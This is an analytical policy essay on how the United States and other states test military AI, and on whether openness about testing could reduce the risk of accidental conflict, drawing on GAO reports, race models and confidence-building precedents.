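The Pentagon's policy on "Responsible AI", its term for AI that is safe, lawful and trustworthy, predates the present push for speed. In October 2026 GAO reported on how the department was carrying it out. A division of CDAO is supposed to build trust in AI by rigorously assessing, testing and monitoring it. By February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The department then had 378 known AI use cases, or about 126 for each person in the division. CDAO told GAO that the real total was probably higher.

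The services do most of the testing of those systems, and the division gives them tools and guidance, so its vacancies are likely to hurt most where a service has little expertise of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the GAO report, adds that the ten posts date from a 2023 memo and that CDAO thought it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while restructuring. The council where the services are meant to share solutions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, officials from four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought collaboration would have helped with. The council still has no charter, so GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

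GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use case each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the answers included:

| Question | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Will somebody continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three didn't know |
| Has your office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
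| Do any of the system's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |

GAO warns that the ten cases can't represent all 378, and most of the survey took place in summer 2025, before the new strategy. A system might also have a demanding accuracy requirement that nobody has linked to a tenet, so a missing label doesn't prove that the system went untested. The three uncertain answers about monitoring are harder to excuse, because the assurance of learned software depends so much on monitoring.

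Bot Mutiny reports some practical obstacles. The Marine Corps couldn't get the Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force complained that some suppliers wouldn't reveal enough about their data and models. The department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing.

The January strategy also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI", which, according to GAO, now includes using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Suppliers' usage policies were never a substitute for military testing, and a government has good reasons not to let a company decide how it fights. But these policies could stop a military from using a model for tasks its maker considered it unfit for. If the Pentagon removes them, it has to do more of its own checking that a model is fit for a task.

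### A thousand targets in a day

Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 air campaign against Iran, shows how much could depend on that checking. According to published figures collected by Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Project Maven that puts the fastest targeting rate since then at 5,000 in a day.

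These figures come from press reports, Pentagon data and a book, and they measure different things. A target that software proposes isn't yet a strike, and nobody has said how many of the 13,000 strikes began as proposals from the model. The figures also don't include an error rate or show how many mistakes the reviewers caught. If one proposal in 100 was wrong, the first day's list contained about ten mistakes before review.

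People could have reviewed 1,000 targets in a day. At ten minutes each, the work takes 167 hours, or seven people on duty around the clock. Reviewing 5,000 would take 35 people on duty, which a large headquarters can supply. Ten minutes may well be enough to notice that a barracks is now a clinic if reviewers can check the target against fresh imagery and a list of protected sites. The review is much weaker if they read only the model's own summary, because they are then mostly checking how it is written.

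We also don't know what tests the system had passed. Under the zero-failure formula, testers would have needed 2,995 varied proposals without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that no more than one in 1,000 was wrong. Somebody who knew the right answer would have had to check each one. That is three times the first day's output, which is a lot of work but feasible for a military that can plan 13,000 strikes.

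On 1 May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the department raised the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. This makes it less dependent on any one company but gives testers far more models to check. Kane and Chaudhry say the department hasn't added enough testers, facilities or lawyers to match.

### Does testing cost more lives than it saves?

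Hegseth's case for speed is better than his critics sometimes admit. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. In other words, the Pentagon should accept more failed programmes so that soldiers don't have to fight without working equipment. Nobody holds an inquiry when a jammer arrives six months late, but a delay in testing can kill people just as a faulty weapon can.

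Suppose a brigade loses four soldiers a week to small drones, and a new jammer would halve that. Waiting 13 weeks for a test would mean 26 more deaths if the jammer works. But suppose there is a one-in-five chance that it doesn't work and disrupts the brigade's own radios, causing three extra deaths a week, and that the brigade would notice and switch it off within four weeks. On average, fielding the jammer immediately would save about 21 lives and lose between two and three, so the commander should clearly field it.

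Now suppose the fault is subtle and nobody notices for two years. The expected cost rises to about 62 lives, and the commander should test first. So the argument turns on how quickly people in the field would discover a fault. (It also depends on whether a 13-week test would find it, which earlier examples give reason to doubt.)

Supporters of rapid deployment also argue that militaries learn faster from use in the field than from a test range. This is true of the jammer, because soldiers know within days whether drones are still getting through. The argument is much weaker for software that recommends targets. If a bomb hits the wrong building, the crew may never find out, and the model's developers almost certainly won't unless somebody investigates and tells them. A military can therefore carry out thousands of strikes and learn very little about whether the targets were correct.

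Another argument is that the old procedures suited hardware, and the evidence for this is strong. In December 2025, before the new strategy, GAO recommended 13 changes to the Pentagon's policies, including involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds and getting continual feedback from users. The department fully accepted seven and partly accepted five. Earlier that year, CNAS had pointed out that test-range safety rules designed for crewed aircraft can be unnecessarily slow for uncrewed ones, since a crash is less likely to kill anyone. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, think many of the barriers it removed should have gone long ago.

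But all of these reforms need testers. A programme that tests in short rounds needs them every week rather than once at the end, and it needs people to build the simulations and automated tools that make quick tests possible. The Pentagon halved the oversight office, left most of the responsible-AI posts empty and gave staff 30 days to deploy each new model, when it could have cut procedures and added testers. I doubt its capacity to test has kept up, though the classified record could change that judgement.

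### The United Kingdom

British policy covers more than weapons. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published Part 1 of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which is binding on the ministry and the armed forces. It applies to AI throughout its life, including AI for decision support, the largest gap in the American directive. Each major part of the ministry must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and teams must assess a system's risks and gather evidence that it is dependable. JSP 936 leaves teams to set the pass marks, because one document could not set them for both a logistics tool and a missile. The ministry's testing guidance of January 2026 is more practical but not binding.

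Britain has no office like DOT&E that reports to the legislature on whether weapons work. The Defence Safety Authority is independent of programmes, but it regulates safety rather than military effectiveness. QinetiQ, a private company that also sells defence technology, has run most of the Ministry of Defence's test ranges under a long-term contract since 2003. The ministry therefore needs enough experts of its own to judge whether QinetiQ's results are sound.

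The ministry rarely publishes test results, but it publishes some accident inquiries. One covered a Watchkeeper drone that crashed in west Wales in 2018. The aircraft had already begun to abort its landing automatically when its operator, who thought it was running off the runway, cut the engine. The inquiry gave outsiders a good account of how people and automation can work against each other. There is no comparable public record of how programmes have applied JSP 936, and lawyers' reviews of new weapons are not public either.

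### China

China has a formal system for testing weapons, and its outline is public. Xi Jinping signed a regulation on equipment testing that took effect in February 2022. Xinhua, the state news agency, described a sequence similar to the American one, running from performance tests through operational tests to assessment of equipment in service. The announcement cited the trend towards "intelligent" equipment as a reason to improve test methods. The armed forces also have their own technical standards, known as GJB, which cover areas such as software development and quality management. Many of these are not public, so outsiders can't tell how far they deal with machine-learning models.

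China's Equipment Development Department, which answers to the Central Military Commission, oversees both the testing and the purchase of weapons, so it is less independent than DOT&E, at least on paper. There is also reason to doubt that the system always works as written. Li Shangfu, who led the department from 2017 to 2022, became defence minister and then lost the post, and in 2024 the Communist Party expelled him for bribery. Although his case doesn't show that anyone falsified a test, of AI or of anything else, it does show that outsiders shouldn't treat written rules as proof of practice in China, just as they shouldn't in the United States.

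Some of the best evidence on China comes from analysts who read Chinese. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles. Chinese defence experts worried about shortages of good military data and about whether they could trust AI systems in war, much as American testers do. The articles are useful because they were written for Chinese readers. But the writers are mostly researchers, not testers with results to report, and some may exaggerate problems they want funding to solve. Such evidence may also be getting scarcer, since China restricted foreign access to parts of its main academic journal database in 2023.

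None of this shows whether the Chinese military tests AI well. It may have excellent tests that it keeps secret, or it may field systems that its own experts distrust.

### India and France

India's Chief of Defence Staff launched a framework for evaluating military AI, *Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ETAI), in October 2024. It gives the armed forces five criteria for judging AI: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The services already run trials of equipment before they buy it, and could apply the framework in those trials. There is no public record of whether they do, or of whether a system has ever failed. India hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 doesn't oblige it to review new weapons.

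In France, the procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), manages weapons programmes and runs its own test centres. Its engineers therefore know a weapon well by the time they test it, and the government doesn't depend on a contractor for the expertise. But the DGA is also judging its own programmes. France has published much less about how it tests AI than about the ethics of using it. In 2021, the defence ministry's ethics committee published an opinion that rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons and accepted partly autonomous ones under conditions.

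### Five states compared

An empty public record in the last two columns is not evidence that a state doesn't test.

| State | Main published rule | Independence of testers | Publication of results | Known practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 for weapons; 2024 manual for operational tests of AI, which excludes generative AI | Service test agencies separate from programmes; DOT&E reports to Congress, with far fewer staff since 2025 | Yearly summaries for some programmes; most full reports stay closed | Extensive testing of major weapons; GAO found uneven oversight in ten AI use cases |
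| United Kingdom | JSP 936, for all military AI | Independent safety regulators; no counterpart to DOT&E; a contractor runs most ranges | Some accident inquiries, few test results | Little public evidence on how programmes apply JSP 936 |
| China | 2022 regulation on equipment testing; GJB standards, many not public | One department oversees both testing and purchasing | Almost none | Known mainly through Chinese journal articles, which discuss problems more than results |
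| India | ETAI framework, 2024 | The services run their own trials | Almost none for AI | No public record of how the services have used ETAI |
| France | 2021 ethics opinion on autonomy in weapons, which is advisory | The procurement agency runs its own test centres | Almost none for AI | Established test centres; little public detail on AI |

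## Why might openness about testing make conflict less likely?

Most of the states in that comparison publish very little about how they test military AI, partly to hide their weapons' faults from enemies. But rivals who know nothing about a state's testing may assume the worst. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out the case for more openness in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They suggest, among other things, that governments could publicly stress the importance of testing, publish their test procedures without technical details of the weapons, and promote common standards. They offer these as ideas to study rather than as recommendations.

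The case for openness combines three claims, and each could be true without the others:

- Better testing prevents accidents that a rival could mistake for an attack.
- A state that believes its rival tests carefully feels less pressure to field untested systems itself.
- A rival that knows how a state tests its weapons can more easily recognise a malfunction as a malfunction.

Better testing would prevent accidents even if it stayed secret. The claims about pressure and malfunctions depend on what the rival knows and believes.

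### Accidents that look like attacks

Rival forces meet in places such as the South China Sea and the border between India and China. An officer there can follow a vague order to defend the country's claims without starting a war. CNAS points out that a drone will follow its programming even when it no longer suits the situation, and that commanders who have lost contact can't call it back. The drone may cause a crisis just by crossing a border, even if it doesn't shoot at anyone.

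In 2003, Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft, so nobody took their mistakes for an attack. If the same software had misclassified a Russian aircraft near a NATO border and a crew had shot it down, Russian leaders would have had to decide whether NATO had done it deliberately. Tests that led engineers to tighten the software's criteria would have reduced that risk, whether or not the Russians knew about them.

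However, better testing may lead to more use. Georgetown University's *Building Trust Through Testing* summarises a 2020 report in which Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz argue that robust testing would increase trust in military AI and so speed up its deployment. Suppose testing cuts dangerous failures from one in 1,000 missions to one in 10,000, and the navy then flies 20 times as many missions. The number of dangerous failures would double. A lower failure rate therefore doesn't guarantee fewer incidents, though this is no reason to test less.

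Some of the most dangerous failures are also among the hardest to find in testing, because they arise when rival states' systems interact. A navy can test its drones only against its own imitation of a rival's drones. When the two states' systems meet for the first time, they may react to each other in ways that neither side saw in testing, as trading algorithms sometimes do in financial markets.

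CNAS also raises the objection that helping a rival test its weapons properly will make them work better in a war. Russia's neighbours, for example, benefit if its drones are reliable in peacetime, but would be better off with unreliable ones if fighting started. Sharing only general procedures reduces this problem, but it also improves the rival's testing less.

### The pressure to rush

CNAS fears that states will skip tests because they think their rivals are skipping them. Each state that does so gives the others a reason to do the same. Whether openness can stop this depends on what a state would gain by rushing while its rival tests.

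Suppose two states each choose between testing a new drone for a year and fielding it now. The table gives the payoff to one of them.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| State tests | 8 | 2 |
| State rushes | 6 | 4 |

With these numbers, the state prefers to do whatever its rival does. It should test if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to test, so credible evidence that the rival will test could change its decision. But if rushing while the rival tests were worth 9 instead of 6, the state would rush regardless of what it expected the rival to do. Openness would then only reassure the state that its rival would be slow.

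*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a possible race to build superintelligence, calls situations like the one in the table "trust dilemmas". It also notes that verification doesn't change the payoffs, so it can't help states that would rather cheat.

Most military AI probably fits the table in peacetime. An unreliable drone harms its owner first, and fielding it a year late is rarely decisive. The gains from rushing are much larger when war is close. CNAS suggests that pressure to rush may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War, and notes that in the Second World War Germany diverted money to jets and ballistic missiles that matured only after the war. Openness about testing is therefore likely to be least effective at reducing this pressure when the danger of war is greatest.

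Some experimental evidence suggests that people match a rival's level of care. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their risk of a setback at the end. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, this raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 80%.

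The researchers found this pattern only after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90%, for example, did not significantly change how often people played unsafe. The players also saw each other's choices with certainty, which governments can't do. And in some situations players took more risks when they were behind, so a state may still rush if a careful rival is clearly ahead.

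### Recognising a malfunction

If a drone fires on a ship, the ship's government has to decide whether somebody ordered the attack. Governments face the same problem when a soldier fires, but a drone adds the possibility that no human intended the shot. A reputation for careful testing may make it harder for the drone's owner to explain a malfunction.

Suppose that in a tense month there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a state orders such an attack. If the state tests its drones badly, there might be a one-in-100 chance that one fires by mistake. If a drone fires, the odds are then ten to one that it malfunctioned. Suppose instead that careful testing cuts the chance of a mistake to one in 10,000. The odds are then ten to one that the attack was deliberate, and a rival that knows how good the testing is has good reason to doubt the state's claim that it was a mistake.

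The careful state still causes far fewer misunderstandings. Over 10,000 such months, its drones would fire by mistake about once, while the careless state's drones would do so about 100 times. Even if the rival misread only one in eleven of the careless state's mistakes, there would be about nine false alarms.

A rival learns more from knowing *how* a weapon fails. Suppose the careful state has told others that its drones usually climb and transmit a fault signal after a malfunction. If half of all malfunctions look like this and only one deliberate attack in 100 does, seeing the pattern raises the probability that the incident was a malfunction from 9% to 83%. But an attacker can copy the pattern. If half of all deliberate attacks also showed it, the probability would stay at 9%.

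In March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile didn't use machine learning, but Pakistan still had to judge whether the launch was an accident, as it would with an AI-enabled weapon. Pakistan did not retaliate. India publicly admitted the accident two days later and eventually dismissed three officers for ignoring procedures. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody, and a single shot was an unlikely way to start a war. Those facts probably did more to calm the crisis than anything Pakistan knew about Indian testing. The two countries have a hotline for preventing accidental escalation, yet Pakistan complained that India hadn't told it promptly.

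### Why a rival would believe it

Even a careless state can announce that it tests carefully, so rivals have little reason to believe an announcement alone. They have more reason to believe a costly signal, an act that a careless state would find too burdensome to imitate. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applies four kinds of costly signal to AI and includes testing among its examples.

| Kind | When the state pays | Example |
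|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | Large investments in test ranges |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continued verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost later | Models that are easier to interpret, which may save time in later tests |

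Quek (2021) introduced the last two kinds in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* and tested all four in experiments. Each could make a signal more credible when its cost was high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

Some of these signals suit testing better than others. A government that ties its hands suffers only if somebody catches it breaking its word, and outsiders can't easily see a skipped test. A rich military can build a test range and hardly use it. Instalment costs look most promising, because machine-learning systems need continued testing and a careless state would have to keep up the pretence for years.

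Whether a state sends the signal depends on the benefits and drawbacks. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to a state, perhaps because its rival then keeps fewer forces on alert. Opening its tests to outsiders has a drawback of 4 for a careful state, mostly staff time and embarrassment over small faults. For a careless state the drawback is 15, because it must either start testing properly or show everyone that it doesn't.

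| | Careful state | Careless state |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being believed | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of openness | 4 | 15 |
| Gain from openness | 6 | −5 |
| Gain if openness also gives away secrets worth 8 | −2 | −13 |

If openness reveals no secrets, only the careful state opens up, so rivals can treat openness as proof of care and silence as a bad sign. If the loss of secrets lowers the value of openness by 8 for both states, neither opens up, and rivals cannot tell them apart.

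The careful state will stay open as long as the secrets it loses are worth less than 6. It could remove sensitive details from its reports, but this may also help a careless state hide its failures. Suppose removing them cuts the loss of secrets from 8 to 3 and the careless state's other losses from 15 to 6. The careful state then loses 7 by opening and the careless one loses 9. Each would lose 10 by staying closed, so both open up and rivals cannot tell which is careful. Reciprocity may work better. If the rival opened its own tests in return, and each state valued this at 5, the careful state would be 3 better off open than closed, even after losing secrets worth 8. The careless state would still be 8 worse off.

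Openness about military AI is likely to expose many secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by Vaynman and Volpe, who argue that checking a technology requires more openness when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and exposes more secrets when the technology is closely integrated with other systems. Both conditions apply to military AI. The same vision model could guide a crop sprayer or a missile, and an inspector who examines the missile's software may also learn about its sensors.

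Even a believable signal can go out of date. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that a government's intentions can change, and that a state may behave well only until it becomes strong enough to stop doing so. Both problems affect testing. A rival that trusted American tests in 2024 because of DOT&E's independence would have had to reconsider that trust after Hegseth's cuts to the office in May 2025. A state may also test carefully for years and then stop when a war makes speed more valuable.

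### When knowing more makes a race worse

Several formal models of technology races suggest that information about rivals can be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the team's safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone.

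The outcome also depends on enmity, which is 1 if a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster and 0 if it doesn't care who wins. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Setting | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

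When enmity between teams is high, knowing the rival's capability raises the risk from 33% to 42%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, but they win only if the other team is weak too. In a second setting, the teams are less hostile and differ less in capability, so cutting safety matters more. The risk is higher overall, but knowing the rival's capability reduces it from 78% to 67%.

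*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the model more realistic by adding luck. A lead improves a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and the size of the improvement depends on a parameter called decisiveness. In this version, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In one example, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge stops being safer when decisiveness reaches 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. Most military AI is probably less decisive than that, because a slightly better truck detector seldom determines which state wins a rivalry.

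The same researchers illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have slowed that race. But the public launch of Sputnik in 1957, which revealed accurate information about Soviet rocketry, led Eisenhower to speed up the American satellite programme. These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

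Two newer models by Fudenberg and Koh look at when rivals can agree to slow down. Both are about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think they may apply to competition between the United States and China. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that restraint is harder to sustain when each side can hide its latest capabilities for a while, because a side that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each side can stop for good but isn't sure that the other is rational enough to stop too. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each side loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes possible again.

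All of these models are about knowing how capable a rival is or whether it has stopped. Supporters of open testing want rivals to know how careful a state is. A state that explains who approves its weapons, whether its testers are independent and what triggers a new test reveals a lot about its care but little about its capability. Publishing a detection rate in heavy rain would reveal much more about capability. The danger that a leader cuts corners because a rival is close behind comes from information about capability, so the race models are a better argument against publishing performance figures than against publishing procedures.

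Information about risks is hard to separate completely from information about capabilities. When Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, competitors also learned that Anthropic had a model capable of finding them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models warnings from one AI company that a rival might read as news of progress. In the model, companies with the most to lose from a faster rival stay silent more often. Paying companies to publish warnings produces more of them, but can also make each one more likely to speed up the rival. Without such payments, if a company's only reason to warn is to reduce the risk of a shared accident, its warnings reduce that risk overall, even though some of them speed up the rival.

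A military equivalent would be a state publishing its procedure for testing swarms of 500 drones. Rivals would learn that it takes testing seriously, and that it probably has such a swarm or expects to have one soon.

### Earlier confidence-building measures

States have long used other kinds of openness to avoid accidental war. Confidence-building measures are planned procedures that states use to prevent hostilities, avoid escalation and build trust. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), traces the modern idea to the Cold War. The measures have a mixed record, and their effect is hard to measure because states often agree to them when relations are already improving.

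The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to stop their warships from harassing each other and manoeuvring dangerously. It also set up regular consultations. Many people credit it with reducing the risk of accidental escalation, although it didn't end confrontations. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

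This agreement resembles test openness less than its popularity in debates about AI suggests. A captain could see whether the other ship was following the rules, and following them gave away no secrets, but nobody can see from a ship whether engineers tested a drone properly. CNAS also proposes an agreement on how autonomous systems should behave near other states' forces. That would be much closer to the agreement at sea, because other states could observe the behaviour without seeing the code. The regular consultations held under the agreement at sea are easier to copy for testing, since officials could meet each year to discuss accidents and how they had changed their tests.

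Such agreements don't always work. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements about encounters at sea or in the air, but incidents continued. Agreements between India and China didn't prevent deadly fighting on their border in 2020, though CNAS thinks the agreements probably saved lives, because both sides mostly avoided using firearms.

Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to notify each other at least 24 hours before test launches of long-range ballistic missiles. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should come down. The agreement is the closest precedent for the claim about malfunctions, because advance notice helps a rival interpret an alarming event correctly. A state can't give notice of a malfunction as it can of a test launch, but it could announce where and when it will operate autonomous systems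 and what they do if they lose contact.

The information also has to reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a scientific rocket from Norway and took it for a possible American missile. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice hadn't reached the crews, and the alert went up to President Yeltsin. Experts dispute how close Russia came to retaliating. Similarly, a thorough report on a drone's failures wouldn't help a ship's captain who had a minute to decide how to respond if the report had only reached the foreign ministry.

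Thirty-five states agreed in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 to give notice of large military exercises and to invite observers voluntarily. The Stockholm Document of 1986 made the measures verifiable, and the Vienna Document of 1990 added yearly exchanges of military information. American inspectors visited a Soviet exercise near Minsk in 1987, which would have been very unlikely a few years earlier.

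Inviting foreign officers to watch a weapons test would look much like inviting them to a military exercise, but they would learn much less. At an exercise, they can count tanks and judge whether an army is preparing to attack. After watching ten flawless drone flights, they still can't confidently rule out that the drone fails one time in four. The host also chooses the drone, the weather and the day.

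States can also exploit the details of such rules. Before its 2017 Zapad exercise, Russia declared about 12,700 troops, just below the 13,000 that would have required it to invite observers, while Western governments estimated several times as many. In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain its troop movements. Russia didn't answer, and invaded less than two weeks later. The document couldn't prevent a deliberate attack, but Russia's silence was a useful warning because it had agreed to answer such questions. States have no comparable duty to explain their AI tests to one another, so other states can infer much less from a refusal.

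## What could a state disclose about its tests, and would a rival believe it?

A state can choose to explain its AI tests even when it has no duty to. It could publish a page of principles, or invite its rival to test the weapon jointly. More revealing disclosures are usually harder to fake, but they also give an enemy more information about where the weapon fails. The table lists seven disclosures, roughly from least to most revealing.

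| Disclosure | What a rival learns about care | What a rival learns about weaknesses | Could a careless state fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and doctrine | Leaders know that testing matters | Nothing | Easily |
| Test procedures | Who tests, when, and what triggers a new test | Little | Fairly easily, by copying another state's manual |
| Criteria for strictness | How much failure the state says it accepts | The failure rate it aims for | Yes, unless somebody sees results |
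| Summary results | Whether testers fail bad systems | Which systems have problems | With effort, by inventing believable faults every year |
| Incident reports | Whether the state investigates and corrects mistakes | How a system failed at least once | Partly: it can name a false cause but can't hide an accident that others saw |
| Invited observers | Whether trials happen and how testers behave | Performance in the conditions they watch | Yes, by rehearsing |
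| Joint tests | Whether the system passes a test the rival helped design | A great deal | Only with difficulty, if the rival picks the conditions |

The order isn't strict, since a frank report on one accident can give away more than a page of averages.

### Manuals and pass marks

Governments seem most comfortable with general disclosures. In May 2024, Puscas asked delegates at a small UNIDIR workshop to score possible measures from 1 to 4. Publishing best practices and lessons from AI testing scored 3.5 for political acceptability and 3.2 for likely impact. Publishing an outline of how a state carries out legal reviews of its weapons scored 3.0 for acceptability. This difference may be because a state can share general lessons about testing without revealing how it tests its own weapons.

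The United States publishes its test procedures. The Department of Defense cleared its 2025 AI guidebook for unlimited distribution, and a Chinese report-sharing site lists the department's guidebook under a Chinese title. Chinese engineers can therefore read how American testers are supposed to work and borrow their methods. They learn less about how careful American programmes are, because the guidebook isn't binding and a careless state could publish the same guidance.

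A procedure is more convincing if outsiders can check parts of it. They can count the staff positions in a test office, read its budget and look for new test ranges in satellite images. CNAS similarly argues that a state's public statements about testing are more credible when it also invests heavily in testing.

China has published less about procedures, mainly the outline of its 2022 regulation on equipment testing. But at least one Chinese officer has publicly supported confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI. CNAS cites a 2020 article in which Senior Colonel Zhou Bo called for them.

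A state could also publish how strict its tests must be without naming a weapon. It might require 299 varied trials without a failure for a drone that only watches, and 2,995 for one that chooses its own targets. A rival would learn that the state aims for failure rates below 1% and 0.1%, but would learn almost nothing about any particular drone. The rule would only be a promise, but it would be precise enough for someone to notice if an official broke it. Britain's JSP 936 lets each team set its own pass marks, so outsiders have no number to check the ministry against.

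### Results that name faults

The United States offers the best real example of a state publishing summary results. DOT&E's *Annual Reports* are public for every year since 2000, and they name faults in particular weapons. The volume on 2025 reports reliability problems with a new infrared sensor for the F/A-18, according to FlightGlobal. DOT&E's section on missile defence lists cyberattack among its open concerns. A year earlier, DOT&E wrote that it could not assess an army programme for air-launched drones because the programme was too immature and had done too little operational testing.

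The office also publishes totals, which DOT&E compares with the previous nine years.

| Finding | 2025 | 2016 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 systems (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable, which includes reliability, safety and training | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

A rival shouldn't conclude from the first row that American weapons are getting worse. If the true share of effective systems were still 53%, a batch of 11 would contain four or fewer about one year in five. The office also judges its own side's tests, and rated 16 of 26 as adequate, six as partly adequate and four as inadequate.

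A careless state would find these reports hard to imitate, because it would have to invent believable faults in dozens of programmes every year and keep them consistent with what crews, contractors and politicians already know. American law requires the reports, and their main readers are in Congress and the Pentagon, so the office has little reason to write them to impress Beijing. It does have an incentive to dwell on shortages of test ranges and equipment, because its chapter on them asks for investment.

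The signal is weaker for AI because most of the programmes in the 2025 volume are conventional ships, aircraft, missiles and radios. A rival can see that American testers are willing to fail a weapon, but that doesn't show that anybody has tested Agent Network properly.

### What the American cuts tell a rival

A foreign analyst can learn about the cuts to DOT&E from public sources. GAO wrote in June 2026, in a report quoted by Breaking Defense, that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". DOT&E plans to study recent workforce reductions to find out where the Pentagon now lacks expertise. Military Times reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of fast-track programmes, but still doesn't oversee most of them.

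The analyst could reasonably conclude that the United States has become more willing to field weapons with undiscovered faults. The January strategy's pledge to put AI first, reported in Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”*, reinforces that impression. If the rival would test only when it expects the Americans to test, it now has more reason to rush.

But the analyst learned all this from American auditors who publicly criticised the effects of a defence secretary's order. Their criticism is good evidence that the United States still publishes bad news about itself. The remaining test reports are therefore about as believable as before, but they cover fewer programmes.

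Waivers do more damage to the value of published procedures. A rival who reads a manual that always applies knows roughly what testers did, but if the Barrier Removal Board can waive the manual in private, the rival knows only what testers do when there is no waiver. The Pentagon could repair some of this damage by publishing how many AI test requirements the board waived each quarter, and for what kinds of system. That would reveal almost nothing about any weapon. Falsely reporting zero waivers would be risky, because officials, contractors and auditors would know the report was false.

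### Does publishing faults help the enemy?

Publishing a weapon's faults can show an enemy what to attack, and the American reports do include such faults. The 2025 volume says that the navy's supersonic target can't yet imitate the evasive manoeuvres of some anti-ship missiles, and that recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated. From these details, a missile designer could work out which attacks American ships have had the least chance to test against.

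Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, argues that military AI encourages secrecy because the models are opaque and their military effects may be large. Another reason for secrecy is that an enemy can exploit some failures. He can't do much with the news that a sensor breaks down every few hours, because he can't choose when it breaks. But if he learns that a pattern of netting hides tanks from a vision model, he can use it. A sensible rule would be to publish failures that happen by chance and keep secret those that an enemy can cause.

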